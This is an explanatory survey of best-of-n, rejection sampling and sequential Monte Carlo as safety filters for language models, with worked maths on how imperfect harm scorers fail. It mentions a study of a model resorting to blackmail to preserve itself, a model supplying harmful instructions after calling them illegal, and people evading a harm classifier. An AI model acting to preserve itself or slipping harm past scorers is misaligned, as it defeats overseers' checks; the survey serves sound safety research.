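# Best-of-n, rejection sampling and sequential Monte Carlo as safety controls for language models and agents

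## What does it mean to steer a model by choosing among its samples?

Best-of-n, rejection sampling and sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) are methods for controlling what a language model produces without retraining it. Each draws several pieces of text from the model, scores them, and uses the scores to decide which to keep. They can serve as safety controls because a model that answers a request harmfully on one run will often answer it harmlessly on another, and a program that can tell the two answers apart can return the harmless one.

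### One prompt, many outcomes

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of the whole text, so the model defines a probability for every possible continuation of a prompt. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, and at temperature 1 it uses the model's probabilities unchanged.

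This randomness can affect whether a model refuses a harmful request. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests, running each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18 to 28% of the requests. At temperature 1, changing only the seed changed the label for 12 to 24%. One request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones. Labels also changed for 5 to 12% of requests at temperature 0, partly because the judge was inconsistent, so some of the variation is noise. Requests for copyrighted text, where it is debatable whether compliance does harm, were by far the least stable.

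Longer chains of reasoning vary in the same way. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a fictional scenario in which a model can resort to blackmail to preserve itself. They regenerated its reasoning many times from chosen points and sorted the endings into six kinds, from explicit blackmail to acceptance. They argue that a single run is not enough to interpret a reasoning model, because the model defines a distribution over many possible runs.

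A *trajectory* consists of a model's reasoning and answer in one run and, for an agent, its actions and the observations that come back. The *base model*, p0, is the unmodified model that generates the trajectories, and p0(x) is its probability of producing trajectory x. Elsewhere, "base model" often means a model without safety training, but here it can also mean one with extensive safety training. A *harm scorer* is a classifier or reward model that judges a finished trajectory. The *potential* φ(x) is the scorer's output converted to a non-negative weight, which is high for trajectories to favour and low or zero for those to avoid.

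### The target distribution

With these pieces one can write down the distribution one would like to sample from. In the notation of Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, it is

σ(x) = p0(x) · φ(x) / Z, where Z = Σ p0(x) · φ(x).

The sum in Z runs over all possible trajectories for the given prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

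In the simplest case, the potential is 1 for every harmless trajectory and 0 for every harmful one. The sum Z then adds up only the probabilities of the harmless trajectories, so it is the chance that an ordinary run is harmless. The target σ is the base model conditioned on being harmless. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) gives this result for any yes-or-no constraint. If 98% of runs are harmless, each harmless trajectory becomes 1/0.98, or about 1.02, times as probable as before, and the probability of each harmful one drops to zero. If one harmless answer was three times as likely as another, it still is, so the model keeps its style and range of answers as far as the constraint allows.

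Nobody can compute Z exactly for realistic text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens. One can estimate Z from samples, which is easy when harmless runs are common and hard when the trajectories of interest are rare.

In the formula, σ(x) is zero wherever p0(x) is zero, so choosing among samples never yields a trajectory that the base model could not have written. Macar and colleagues call text *on-policy* if the model could plausibly have produced it from what came before, and *off-policy* if not. A handwritten sentence inserted into a model's reasoning is off-policy, and so, usually, is a sentence that the same model wrote in another context. Choosing among samples keeps the text on-policy throughout, but if a model answers some request harmfully every time, there is no harmless answer to choose. The method can also steer a model towards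 harm as well as away from it. Zhao and colleagues ran some of their main tests by steering a small story model towards toxic stories, and they warn that "a single sign change" turns a tool for one purpose into a tool for the other.

### Importance weights

Samples come from p0, or from some other distribution that is easy to draw from, while the aim is to have samples from σ. An *importance weight* corrects for the difference. For a trajectory drawn from a distribution q, it is

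w(x) = p0(x) · φ(x) / q(x).

Suppose an agent has to free space on a full server and only two plans are possible. The base model chooses to delete old logs in 80% of runs and the backups in 20%. The harm scorer rates deleting the backups as possibly harmful, so φ is 1 for the logs and 0.25 for the backups. The products p0 · φ are 0.80 and 0.05, which sum to Z = 0.85, so the target probabilities are 94.1% for the logs and 5.9% for the backups.

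If the samples come from the base model itself, q equals p0 and the weight is φ. Out of 1,000 runs, about 800 have weight 1 and 200 have weight 0.25, for a total weight of 850. Picking one run at random in proportion to its weight gives a backup-deleting plan with probability 50/850, which matches the target's 5.9%. The average weight, 0.85, is an estimate of Z.

If the samples instead come from a differently prompted copy of the model that chooses each plan half of the time, the weights become 1.6 and 0.1. Their average is still 0.85, and the two plans still end up with 94.1% and 5.9%. The correction works for any q that can produce everything the target can, but it works well only if q is close to the target. Otherwise, most samples have almost no weight and a few have nearly all of it. Drawing from σ itself would give every sample the same weight, Z, as Zhao and colleagues note.

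### Judging a text before it is finished

These calculations need a finished trajectory because φ evaluates the trajectory as a whole. But a model writes one token at a time, and harm is often clear only at the end. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for chat products that display text as the model writes it. Ordinary moderation models such as LlamaGuard are designed for complete responses. Openings like "I" or "The" occur in both harmful and harmless responses, so it would be a mistake to label them unsafe because one response that began that way was harmful. The opening "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, but its likely continuations do.

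Even a complete chain of reasoning can mislead about the answer that follows it. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) includes an example in which a model calls a request illegal in its reasoning and then supplies the harmful instructions anyway. The researchers used three safety benchmarks to test how well monitors could predict from the reasoning whether the final response would be safe. GPT-4.1-nano, reading the text, reached F1 scores of 51 to 55 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 100 is perfect). A simple linear classifier that read the model's internal activations reached 69 to 74. So an unfinished run contains some information about how it will end, but much of it is not apparent from the text.

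Forbidding, at each step, any token that would already break a rule can leave the model with no natural way to continue. Lew and colleagues show this with a toy task, completing "The Fed says" without using a word of more than five letters. The filter allows "mortg", which has only five letters so far, but the natural next token would make the word too long.

Suppose a model opens its answer with sentence A or sentence B equally often, and 90% of continuations are harmless after A but only 10% after B. Then 90% of harmless answers begin with A, and the target distribution should match that. A filter that checks only the opening accepts both sentences, because neither is harmful by itself, and leaves the split at 50/50. It will later have to force many of the B openings into endings that the base model rarely gives them.

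The target probability of an unfinished text is proportional to its probability under the base model times the average φ over all the ways the base model might finish it. That average is another sum over an astronomical number of completions. An estimate of it is called a *twist function*, and a method that selects among unfinished texts depends on having a good one.

The three methods differ in when they select. Best-of-n generates n complete trajectories and returns the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling also scores only complete trajectories, but it generates them one at a time and accepts each with a probability that depends on its score, stopping at the first acceptance. SMC selects during generation. It extends many partial trajectories in parallel, and repeatedly drops those with low weight and copies those with high weight. The first two methods use computation to finish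 trajectories that are then discarded. SMC puts more of the computation into promising trajectories, but it has to estimate how a partial trajectory will turn out, and may drop one that would have ended well.

The methods also differ in their aims. *Score × Decoder* (2026), a paper on reducing factual errors, treats best-of-n as optimisation, a search for the single highest-scoring response, and SMC as sampling from a distribution shaped by the score. Rejection sampling belongs with SMC here. The distinction matters a good deal when a harm scorer is imperfect, because searching for the highest score also favours responses that the scorer mistakenly overrates.

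### Why sampling can stand in for retraining

The usual way to change a model's behaviour is to train it with reinforcement learning, which adjusts its parameters so that it earns more of a numerical reward r(x). Reward alone is a poor objective. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best possible model under it would produce only the highest-scoring text, over and over, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the original model:

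J(π) = average reward under π − β · KL(π ‖ p0).

Here π is the model in training, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution departs from another; it is zero only when the two are identical. The coefficient β sets the price of departure. Writing out the divergence and collecting terms turns the objective into

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ σ), with σ(x) = p0(x) · e^(r(x)/β) / Z.

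Z does not depend on π, so the objective is highest when π equals σ. That is the target distribution from before, with e^(r/β) as the potential. Korbak and colleagues read it as Bayesian inference: the base model is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, and σ is the posterior. In the server example, rewards of 0 for the logs and −1.39 for the backups give the potentials 1 and 0.25 when β is 1. Halving β lowers the second potential to about 0.06 and cuts the share of backup-deleting plans in the target from 5.9% to 1.5%. (Zhao and colleagues write the potential as e^(βr), so in their paper a *large* β means strong steering.)

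Training and sampling are thus two ways of approximating the same distribution. Training requires a single round of computation to change the parameters, while sampling requires extra computation for every answer but leaves the parameters unchanged, so it is available to people who can only query a model over the internet. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) apply sampling to agents built on such closed models. With enough computation per task, their sampler outperformed GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, but they measured success at tasks such as web shopping, not harm.

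The equivalence holds for the ideal optimum, which neither reinforcement learning nor sampling necessarily reaches. Zhao and colleagues measured both against the same target, toxic stories from a model with 33 million parameters. PPO, another standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, ended at a divergence KL(π ‖ σ) of 0.98, and single draws guided by learned twist functions ended at 1.11. For the reverse divergence, KL(σ ‖ π), which penalises a method for missing parts of the target, the figures were 1.32 and 1.07. The two methods performed about equally on this small test, and each did better on the divergence that its own training minimises.

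Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian view to separate two kinds of error. One is defining the wrong target, because the reward or harm scorer does not capture what people care about. The other is sampling badly from the right target. More computation can improve the sampling, but it does not fix a bad scorer and may make the results worse.

### From radar to language models

SMC is much older than language models. In *Novel approach to nonlinear/non-Gaussian Bayesian state estimation*, Gordon, Salmond and Smith (1993) introduced the bootstrap filter, now better known as the particle filter, and tested it by tracking a moving target from measurements of its direction but not its distance. The filter keeps a few thousand guesses about the target's position and speed. It moves each guess forward according to a model of the motion, weights it by how well it fits the newest measurement, and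 draws a new set of guesses in proportion to weight. In their simulation, it homed in on the target, while the extended Kalman filter, then the standard method, lost it. Gordon et al. also warned that the guesses may all collapse to a single value, and language-model versions of SMC have the same weakness.

The bootstrap particle filter had precursors. *The Bootstrap (Particle) Filter* (Johansen, 2023), a lecture on its history, cites a 1992 paper by Stewart and McCarty with essentially the same method, and technical reports by Pierre Del Moral and co-authors from 1992 and 1993. The filter has since been used in fields ranging from air traffic control to econometrics.

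Lew and colleagues brought SMC steering to language models in 2023, using constraints that a program can check as the text grows, such as word length. Each new token then gives some evidence about whether the text will meet the constraint. A harm scorer that scores only finished trajectories gives no such evidence before the end. For that case, Zhao and colleagues trained twist functions in 2024 to predict the final score from a partial text. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) applies the same formulation to reasoning, treating a model's chain of reasoning as a trajectory to sample from a reward-weighted target, with the original model as the prior.

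## How do best-of-n and rejection sampling work, and what do they cost?

Best-of-n generates n complete trajectories, a number fixed in advance, while the number that rejection sampling generates depends on how often the base model produces an acceptable one.

### Rejection sampling with a yes-or-no filter

Suppose the harm scorer gives only a verdict, pass or fail. Rejection sampling then works as follows:

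1. Draw a complete trajectory x from the base model.
2. Run the filter on x.
3. If x passes, return it and stop. Otherwise discard it and go back to step 1.

Let a be the pass rate, the probability that a single draw passes. The program returns a particular passing trajectory x on draw k if the first k − 1 draws all fail, which has probability (1 − a)^(k−1), and draw k then produces x, which has probability p0(x). Adding this up over every k gives

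P(return x) = p0(x) · [1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …] = p0(x) / a,

because the series in brackets sums to 1/a. But p0(x)/a is the probability of x under the base model, given that x passes. So the output follows the base model conditioned on passing, exactly. This is the target distribution σ for a potential of 1 or 0, with Z = a, and the program never has to compute Z.

If each draw passes with probability a, the chance of needing more than k draws is (1 − a)^k. Summing this series from k = 0 gives an average of 1/a draws. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to measure the computation that rejection sampling needs. A model that passes 98% of the time needs 1.02 draws on average. One that passes 1% of the time needs an average of 100, and more than 300 in about one run in twenty.

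### Graded scores and the bound M

With a graded score, the program can accept a doubtful trajectory some of the time. To sample from σ, it accepts x with probability

σ(x) / (M · p0(x)).

The density ratio σ(x)/p0(x) is the factor by which the probability of x should change. M is any number at least as large as this ratio for every x, so that no acceptance probability exceeds 1. On average, the program accepts one draw in M.

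Since σ(x)/p0(x) equals φ(x)/Z, the program can avoid computing Z by accepting x with probability φ(x)/φ_max, where φ_max is the highest potential of any trajectory. In the example of the full server, φ is 1 for deleting the logs and 0.25 for deleting the backups, so the program always accepts the first plan and accepts the second with probability 0.25. It accepts 85% of draws, so each accepted plan takes 1.18 draws on average. Of the accepted plans, 0.05/0.85 = 5.9% delete the backups, which matches the target σ.

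That works because φ has a known maximum. Many reward models have no upper limit, and even when the scale has one, nobody knows how close the model can get to it on a given prompt. If M is too small, the acceptance probability of the best trajectories is capped at 1, so they appear less often than they should. The output is correct if M is too large, but most draws are rejected. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, face this problem even with a yes-or-no verifier, because they also limit how far the output may depart from the base model. Their acceptance rule then depends on the pass rate, which is usually unavailable in practice, so they treat it as a setting to tune. They leave sampling with an unknown density ratio as an open problem.

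Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, note that rejection sampling with the potential e^(r/β), which corresponds to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, may need about e^(R/β) draws, where R is the highest possible reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 22,000 draws. They propose a different target, in which the weight grows only linearly with the reward above a cutoff. It needs about R/β draws times a logarithmic factor, and R/β is 10 in this example. They designed it mainly to limit over-optimisation, the loss of true quality from selecting too hard on an imperfect score.

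### Best-of-n

Best-of-n has one setting, the number of samples:

1. Draw n complete trajectories independently from the base model.
2. Score each one.
3. Return the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random.

A perfect scorer ranks every harmless trajectory above every harmful one, so the method returns a harmful trajectory only if all n are harmful. If a single draw is harmful with probability h, the probability of this is h^n. For h = 0.1 and n = 4, it is 1 in 10,000. For h = 0.99, it is still 85% at n = 16 and doesn't fall below 1% until n = 459.

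These figures hold for a single prompt, and an average over many prompts can mislead. Suppose a model answers 10% of requests harmfully every time and the rest harmlessly every time. Its average harm rate is 10%, but best-of-4 does not lower it. Real models lie between this extreme and the independent case. In Larsen's test, most harmful requests got the same verdict on all 20 runs, so selection would have made little difference for those requests.

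Mathematics and coding problems show a similar effect. For each problem, the chance that all n samples fail shrinks exponentially with n, but the average over a benchmark falls much more slowly, roughly as a power law in n. Dorner and colleagues cite a proposed explanation, which is that a minority of very hard problems dominates the average once the easy ones are solved. A number of samples that seems ample for typical requests may therefore do little for the worst ones.

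### How far best-of-n moves the model

Best-of-n does not sample from σ. If no two trajectories have the same score, it returns x with probability

F(x)^n − F⁻(x)^n,

where F(x) is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than x, and F⁻(x) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive this by picturing each draw as a random number between 0 and 1 that marks its rank, so that best-of-n returns the largest of n such numbers. As n grows, the probability piles up on the single highest-scoring trajectory, although none becomes more than n times as probable as before.

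A small KL divergence from the base model suggests that the model has kept most of its abilities. Many papers had given the divergence for best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound:

KL(best-of-n ‖ p0) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

The bound is 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, but the true value can be far lower. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most make the better one certain, which is a divergence of log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The bound is close to the true value when every output is so improbable that n draws are unlikely to contain duplicates. This is usually true of long answers, but seldom of a short refusal that the model repeats word for word.

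Rejection sampling with a yes-or-no filter multiplies the probability of every passing trajectory by 1/a, where a is the pass rate, so its divergence from the original model is log(1/a). With a pass rate of 98%, that is 0.02. On the same prompt, best-of-4 with a fine-grained score has a divergence of up to 0.64, because it ranks the samples even when all four are harmless. If the only aim is to remove harmful outputs, a filter changes the model's output distribution less.

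Rejection sampling is also more accurate than best-of-n for the same average number of samples. Dorner and colleagues proved this under weak assumptions and confirmed it with Qwen and Llama models on mathematics problems. Intuitively, best-of-n has no fixed standard, so it returns a poor sample when the whole batch is poor and discards good samples when the batch contains several. With unlimited computation, the two methods reach the same accuracy. That accuracy depends on how well the scorer separates good samples from bad among its very highest scores, so it cannot be predicted from a trial with few samples.

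### What gets past an imperfect filter

Suppose a filter misses 10% of harmful outputs and flags 5% of harmless ones. If a share h of the base model's outputs is harmful, the pass rate is

a = 0.10 · h + 0.95 · (1 − h),

and the harmful share of accepted outputs is 0.10 · h / a. At h = 1%, the pass rate is 0.001 + 0.9405 = 0.9415, so rejection sampling needs 1.06 draws on average and 0.11% of what it returns is harmful. At h = 90%, the pass rate is 0.09 + 0.095 = 0.185. It now takes 5.4 draws, and 49% of the accepted outputs are harmful.

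| Harmful share, base model | Average draws | Harmful share, accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.06 | 0.11% |
| 10% | 1.16 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 9.5% |
| 90% | 5.4 | 49% |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91% |

The filter passes harmless outputs 9.5 times as often as harmful ones, so it always divides the odds of harm by 9.5. If harm is rare, this removes about nine tenths of it. If the odds of harm start at 9 to 1, they end near 1 to 1, so about half of the outputs that pass are still harmful. The more often the base model produces harmful outputs, the smaller the share of harm the filter removes, and the more samples it needs for each output it accepts.

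Drawing more samples does not make the chosen output safer, because best-of-n with the same filter chooses at random among the outputs that pass, and at h = 90% about half of those are harmful. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) make the same argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* about code checked by incomplete unit tests. Resampling cannot reduce the probability that a wrong program passes, which limits accuracy however many samples are drawn. They also found that weaker models more often produced wrong programs that passed the tests. If harm filters behave similarly, assuming a fixed miss rate of 10% is too optimistic for the worst models.

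A stricter threshold can lower the miss rate but causes more false alarms. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of this approach at Redwood Research. A model continued short excerpts from stories, and a classifier had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. About 2.4% of the test continuations contained an injury. With a very strict threshold, the final classifier missed 2 of the 2,447 continuations with injuries and flagged about a quarter of the harmless continuations. By the formula above, roughly 1 accepted continuation in 37,000 would contain an injury, though this estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only two misses. Human raters preferred the filtered text to the unfiltered text 49.4% of the time. These results apply to ordinary stories. Contractors trying to fool the classifier, using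 a tool that suggested word changes, still succeeded about once every 26 minutes.

The experiment also shows that an average pass rate can understate the number of draws needed. The classifiers rejected about 25% of random continuations but 50 to 60% of those proposed during rejection sampling, probably because difficult prompts need more draws. If nine prompts have a pass rate of 90% and a tenth has one of 5%, an average of 18.5% of draws fail when each prompt gets one draw. Getting an accepted answer to all ten takes about 30 draws, including 20 for the difficult prompt, and two thirds of the 30 fail.

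### When nothing passes

If no trajectory can pass, rejection sampling never ends, so in practice it needs a limit of N draws. The chance that all N fail is (1 − a)^N, which is 13% for N = 10 in the example with a harm rate of 90%. If they all fail, the program has to return something else.

The program can abstain, which in a chat product usually means giving a standard refusal. The outputs it does accept still follow the base model's distribution conditioned on passing, so the method remains exact for those outputs. However, some users with legitimate requests get no answer. Ziegler and colleagues stopped after 100 failed attempts and counted the case as a loss in their quality comparison.

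Algorithms designed for quality rather than safety tend to return an answer even when every sample fails the check. In that case, the rejection sampler of Huang and colleagues draws one extra trajectory and returns it unchecked, and Mukherjee and colleagues do the same in their batched version. This is reasonable for mathematics problems, where a guess is no worse than no answer, but it is a poor choice for safety because the program releases unchecked text mainly on the prompts where the model is most often harmful. In the example, a fresh unchecked draw is harmful 90% of the time. Picking one of the ten rejected trajectories at random is worse, since 99.4% of them are harmful.

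A third option is to return the least bad trajectory. Best-of-n does this by default, so if all n answers are harmful, it still returns the highest-scoring one. Adding a minimum score fixes this, so that the program refuses if the highest-scoring answer falls below it. With a perfect scorer, h^n is then the probability of a refusal instead of the probability of harm.

### Saving time and computation

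Best-of-n generates n full responses per prompt, but it can generate them in parallel, so the user waits little longer than for a single response. Rejection sampling needs fewer generations on average but runs them one after another. A common compromise is to draw small batches and stop once a sample is good enough.

Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, allow at most two batches. After the first, their program knows the best score so far and how long the batch took, which helps predict how long another would take on the same server. It draws a second batch only if the expected improvement outweighs the predicted cost in computation and waiting time. To make scores comparable across prompts, it converts each into a percentile u among the model's own answers to that prompt. The expected gain from m more samples is then

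(1 − u) − (1 − u^(m+1)) / (m + 1).

Four more samples raise the expected quantile of the best sample by 0.31 if the best so far is at the median (u = 0.5), but by 0.02 if it is already at the 90th percentile. In simulations on a benchmark of human preferences, the two-batch method matched the reward of best-of-n with less compute. Other methods, such as BEACON and LAND (both 2026), also stop when the expected gain from another sample no longer justifies the compute, but they are not limited to two batches.

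A stopping rule for a harm filter needs an absolute standard rather than a percentile. If a model answers some request harmfully 99% of the time, an answer at the 90th percentile is still harmful.

Another way to save computation is to stop poor candidates before they are complete. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) describe a program that does this in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*. It starts with as many candidates as fit in a GPU's memory while the texts are short. When the memory is nearly full, it scores the unfinished texts with an ordinary reward model, stops the lowest-scoring fraction (half, in one setting), and continues with the rest. It repeats this as the texts grow, then returns the highest-scoring finished text. In one example, the prompt asks for help hacking into a bank account. An answer that opened with a refusal scored 2.92 early on and 8.19 when complete,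 while one that began to explain how hackers work scored −1.88 and −0.50.

On a set of general instructions, this method achieved rewards on one GPU that best-of-n needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, its answers beat those of best-of-120 66% of the time on average, while answers from best-of-3,840 did so 63% of the time. The advantage was smaller for a model that had already been through alignment training, partly because its answers were shorter, which left less time to stop any of them early. Sun and colleagues did not measure harm, and they expect early scores to predict final ones better on some prompts than on others.

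*Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) applies early rejection to mathematics, using a scorer for unfinished reasoning. The first third of a solution was enough to produce a stable ranking. In theory, the risk of rejecting the best candidate falls exponentially once the gap in expected scores is large compared with the noise. Accuracy rose by up to 3.5% for a Qwen model with four candidates, but by at most 0.3% for a Llama model. Harm may become detectable later in an answer than an error does in a mathematical solution.

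An early mistake does not let harm through unchecked as long as the full harm filter also checks the finished text. But it can remove the only harmless candidates, leaving the system to choose a harmful one or refuse. ST-BoN, a 2025 method that needs no reward model, is riskier in this respect because it keeps the candidate whose early internal states most closely match those of the others. If most candidates are harmful, this would tend to favour a harmful one.

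Speculative rejection does not replace the candidates it stops, so the pool shrinks as the texts get longer, whereas sequential Monte Carlo replaces dropped candidates with copies of the survivors.

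## What happens when the harm scorer is wrong?

Drawing more samples can make the chosen output worse when outputs are ranked by a graded score, whereas with a yes-or-no filter it leaves the harmful share of accepted outputs unchanged. A larger batch is more likely to contain an answer whose score is far too high, and best-of-n returns that answer. Once over-optimisation sets in, drawing more samples raises the score of the chosen output but lowers its true quality or safety.

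### More samples, worse answers

Huang and colleagues worked out how much quality best-of-n can lose in this way. They assume that every output has a true reward between 0 and R, which nobody observes, and a score that approximates it. The scorer's error, ε², is the average squared difference between the two over the base model's outputs. They compare best-of-n with some better policy π*, such as one that gives only correct answers. The coverage coefficient C is the average of π*(x)/p0(x) over the outputs of π*. It is 1 if π* is the base model itself, and large if the base model seldom produces what π* produces. Up to a constant factor, and once n is large enough, the average true reward of best-of-n falls short of that of π* by at most

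R · C · log(R/ε) / n + √(n · ε²).

As n grows, the batch is more likely to contain a good answer, so the first term shrinks. The batch is also more likely to contain an overrated answer, so the second term grows. If R = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, and we leave out the logarithm, both terms are 0.1 at n = 100. At n = 1,000, the first is 0.01 and the second is 0.32.

The second term is large even for such an accurate scorer because ε averages the error over everything the base model writes, while best-of-n picks from the top of the ranking. Suppose the scorer gives 1% of outputs scores that are 0.1 too high and scores the rest correctly. Its mean squared error is then 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, so ε, the square root, is 0.01. If the overrated outputs have the highest scores, best-of-100 returns one of them 63% of the time.

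Huang and colleagues proved that the bound cannot be improved much. They constructed cases in which C is small but the shortfall still grows like √(n · ε²), apart from logarithmic factors. They also showed that, for every n, there is a case in which best-of-n has a shortfall of about ε^(2/3) or more, which is 0.046 when ε = 0.01. The theoretical limit for any method is proportional to √C · ε, which is 0.01 for the same ε when C is 1.

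For harm filtering, the natural comparison is the base model conditioned on being harmless. If a share a of the base model's outputs is harmless, C is 1/a. Because the ratio π*(x)/p0(x) is the same for every harmless output, a stronger theorem applies, in which the first term falls exponentially with n, and n only needs to be about C · log(R/ε). With ε = 0.01, that is about 5 samples for a model that is harmless 98% of the time and about 460 for one harmless 1% of the time. The second term is then 0.02 for the first model and 0.21 for the second, so a flawed scorer does the most damage with the models that most need selection.

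Huang and colleagues measured accuracy on questions with known answers, not harm. They drew 20,000 answers to each problem and simulated smaller batches by sampling from that pool. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, they scored answers with OASST, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters. As n increased, accuracy rose and then fell, while the score kept rising. With the small model Phi-3-Mini, best-of-8,192 was 5.6% less accurate than a single draw. With three larger reward models, best-of-8,192 improved accuracy by 4 to 13%, so selecting from that many answers did not always cause over-optimisation. But developers seldom know the n at which accuracy starts to fall, and it can differ from prompt to prompt.

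### Separating caution from computation

In best-of-n, the number of samples sets both the cost and the strength of selection. Huang and colleagues designed their rejection sampler, InferenceTimePessimism, to separate the two. It rests on an inequality that holds for any policy π:

average size of the scorer's error under π ≤ √(C(π) · ε²),

where C(π) is the average of π(x)/p0(x) over the outputs of π. (This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.) A policy that stays close to the base model in this sense cannot run into many of the scorer's mistakes. The χ² divergence of π from the base model is (C(π) − 1)/2, so a penalty on it limits the damage directly. The more common KL penalty depends on the logarithm of the ratio, and so is more lenient towards a policy that makes a few outputs enormously more probable. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that the KL-penalised target can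 miss the best achievable guarantee at every setting of β.

The policy that maximises the average score minus β times the χ² divergence gives output x the probability

p0(x) · max(0, (r̂(x) − λ)/β),

where r̂(x) is the score and λ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the base model's answers score 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 1.0 equally often, and β is 0.25. The cutoff is then 0.43. Answers scoring 0.2 disappear, and the other three groups get about 7%, 37% and 57% of the probability. The top group becomes 2.27 times as probable as before. Best-of-20 would return an answer from that group more than 99% of the time.

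The program first draws a batch to estimate λ, then uses rejection sampling to draw from this policy. Extra samples make the estimate more accurate and an acceptance more likely, but they do not sharpen the target policy. If 1.0 is the highest possible score, no output becomes more than 2.27 times as probable, whether the program draws 20 samples or 20,000. Only β controls how cautious the policy is, and a larger β makes it more cautious. Once n reaches the number of draws the sampler needs, the guarantee holds for every larger n, so accuracy can decline towards the guaranteed level but not below it.

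With β near ε/√C, the shortfall matches the theoretical limit up to a constant. Developers know neither ε nor C, so they have to tune β on test problems, as Huang and colleagues did. On GSM8K with the weak OASST scorer, the method finished 0.9% above a single draw instead of 5.6% below it. With the largest reward model, it gained 12.4%, against 13.1% for best-of-n. Many differences across tasks were within the margin of error, and the choice of scorer often mattered more than the algorithm.

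Later papers disagree about how much caution is appropriate. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) judges methods by win rate, which is how often one answer beats another, instead of average reward. By that measure, best-of-n is optimal if n is well tuned, but it still over-optimises when n is too large, and the paper proposes a regularised version that does not. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) argues that Huang and colleagues' approach is too conservative in practice because it passes over better answers that are only slightly unusual. It proposes another form of pessimism, which kept improving with n in the paper's main example. *Whether or Where?* (2026) describes Best-of-Tails, which estimates how heavy the upper tail of the scores is and uses the estimate to choose between bolder and more cautious selection.

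### How much more likely can a missed harm become?

For safety, the average error of a scorer matters less than the worst thing it overlooks. Let U be a set of harmful outputs to which the base model gives a total probability p. Best-of-n can return an output from U only if at least one of the n draws falls in U, so

P(best-of-n returns an output in U) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ n · p.

This cap holds for any scorer, even one that an attacker designed. It also explains the second term in Huang and colleagues' bound. If no output becomes more than n times as probable, C(π) is at most n, and the average error is at most √(n · ε²).

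The first inequality becomes an equality when the scorer ranks everything in U above all other outputs. U might be code with a hidden flaw that otherwise looks unusually clean and careful. If the base model writes such code once in 1,000 runs, it appears in 1 − 0.999^64, or 6.2%, of best-of-64 outputs. At n = 4 the figure is 0.4%, and at n = 1,000 it is 63%. A scorer that misses the flaw and neither favors nor penalizes such code leaves the rate at 0.1%. A yes-or-no filter that passes 94% of outputs, including all the flawed ones, raises it to 0.106%.

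Selection therefore has two opposite effects on safety. Suppose 10% of a model's outputs contain harm that the scorer recognises, and another 0.1% contain harm that it rates above everything else. Best-of-n returns recognised harm only if all n samples contain it, and overlooked harm if any sample does. The total is

0.1^n + 1 − 0.999^n.

| Samples | Recognised harm | Overlooked harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
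| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 16 | about 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 64 | about 0 | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| 256 | about 0 | 23% | 23% |

Harm is lowest here with three samples, and with more than 106 it is higher than with no selection. A test that used the same scorer to judge the outputs would show harm falling steadily towards zero, because that scorer does not measure the overlooked part of the harm.

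### Selecting at every step

A program can also select during a run by proposing n candidates for the next sentence or action, keeping the highest-scoring one and continuing from there. Each choice can make the selected step up to n times as probable. A trajectory's probability is the product of its steps' probabilities, so T choices can make a trajectory up to n^T times as probable, instead of n times after one.

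Suppose an agent causes harm only if it takes three particular steps in a row, each with a probability of 1% under the base model. Without selection, one run in a million causes harm. If a flawed scorer ranks each of these steps highest, choosing the best of 8 candidates at every step raises the probability of each to 1 − 0.99^8, or 7.7%. The harmful sequence then occurs in about 460 runs per million, close to the maximum of 8³ = 512. Choosing once among 8 complete runs would result in harm at most 8 times in a million, while generating a similar amount of text.

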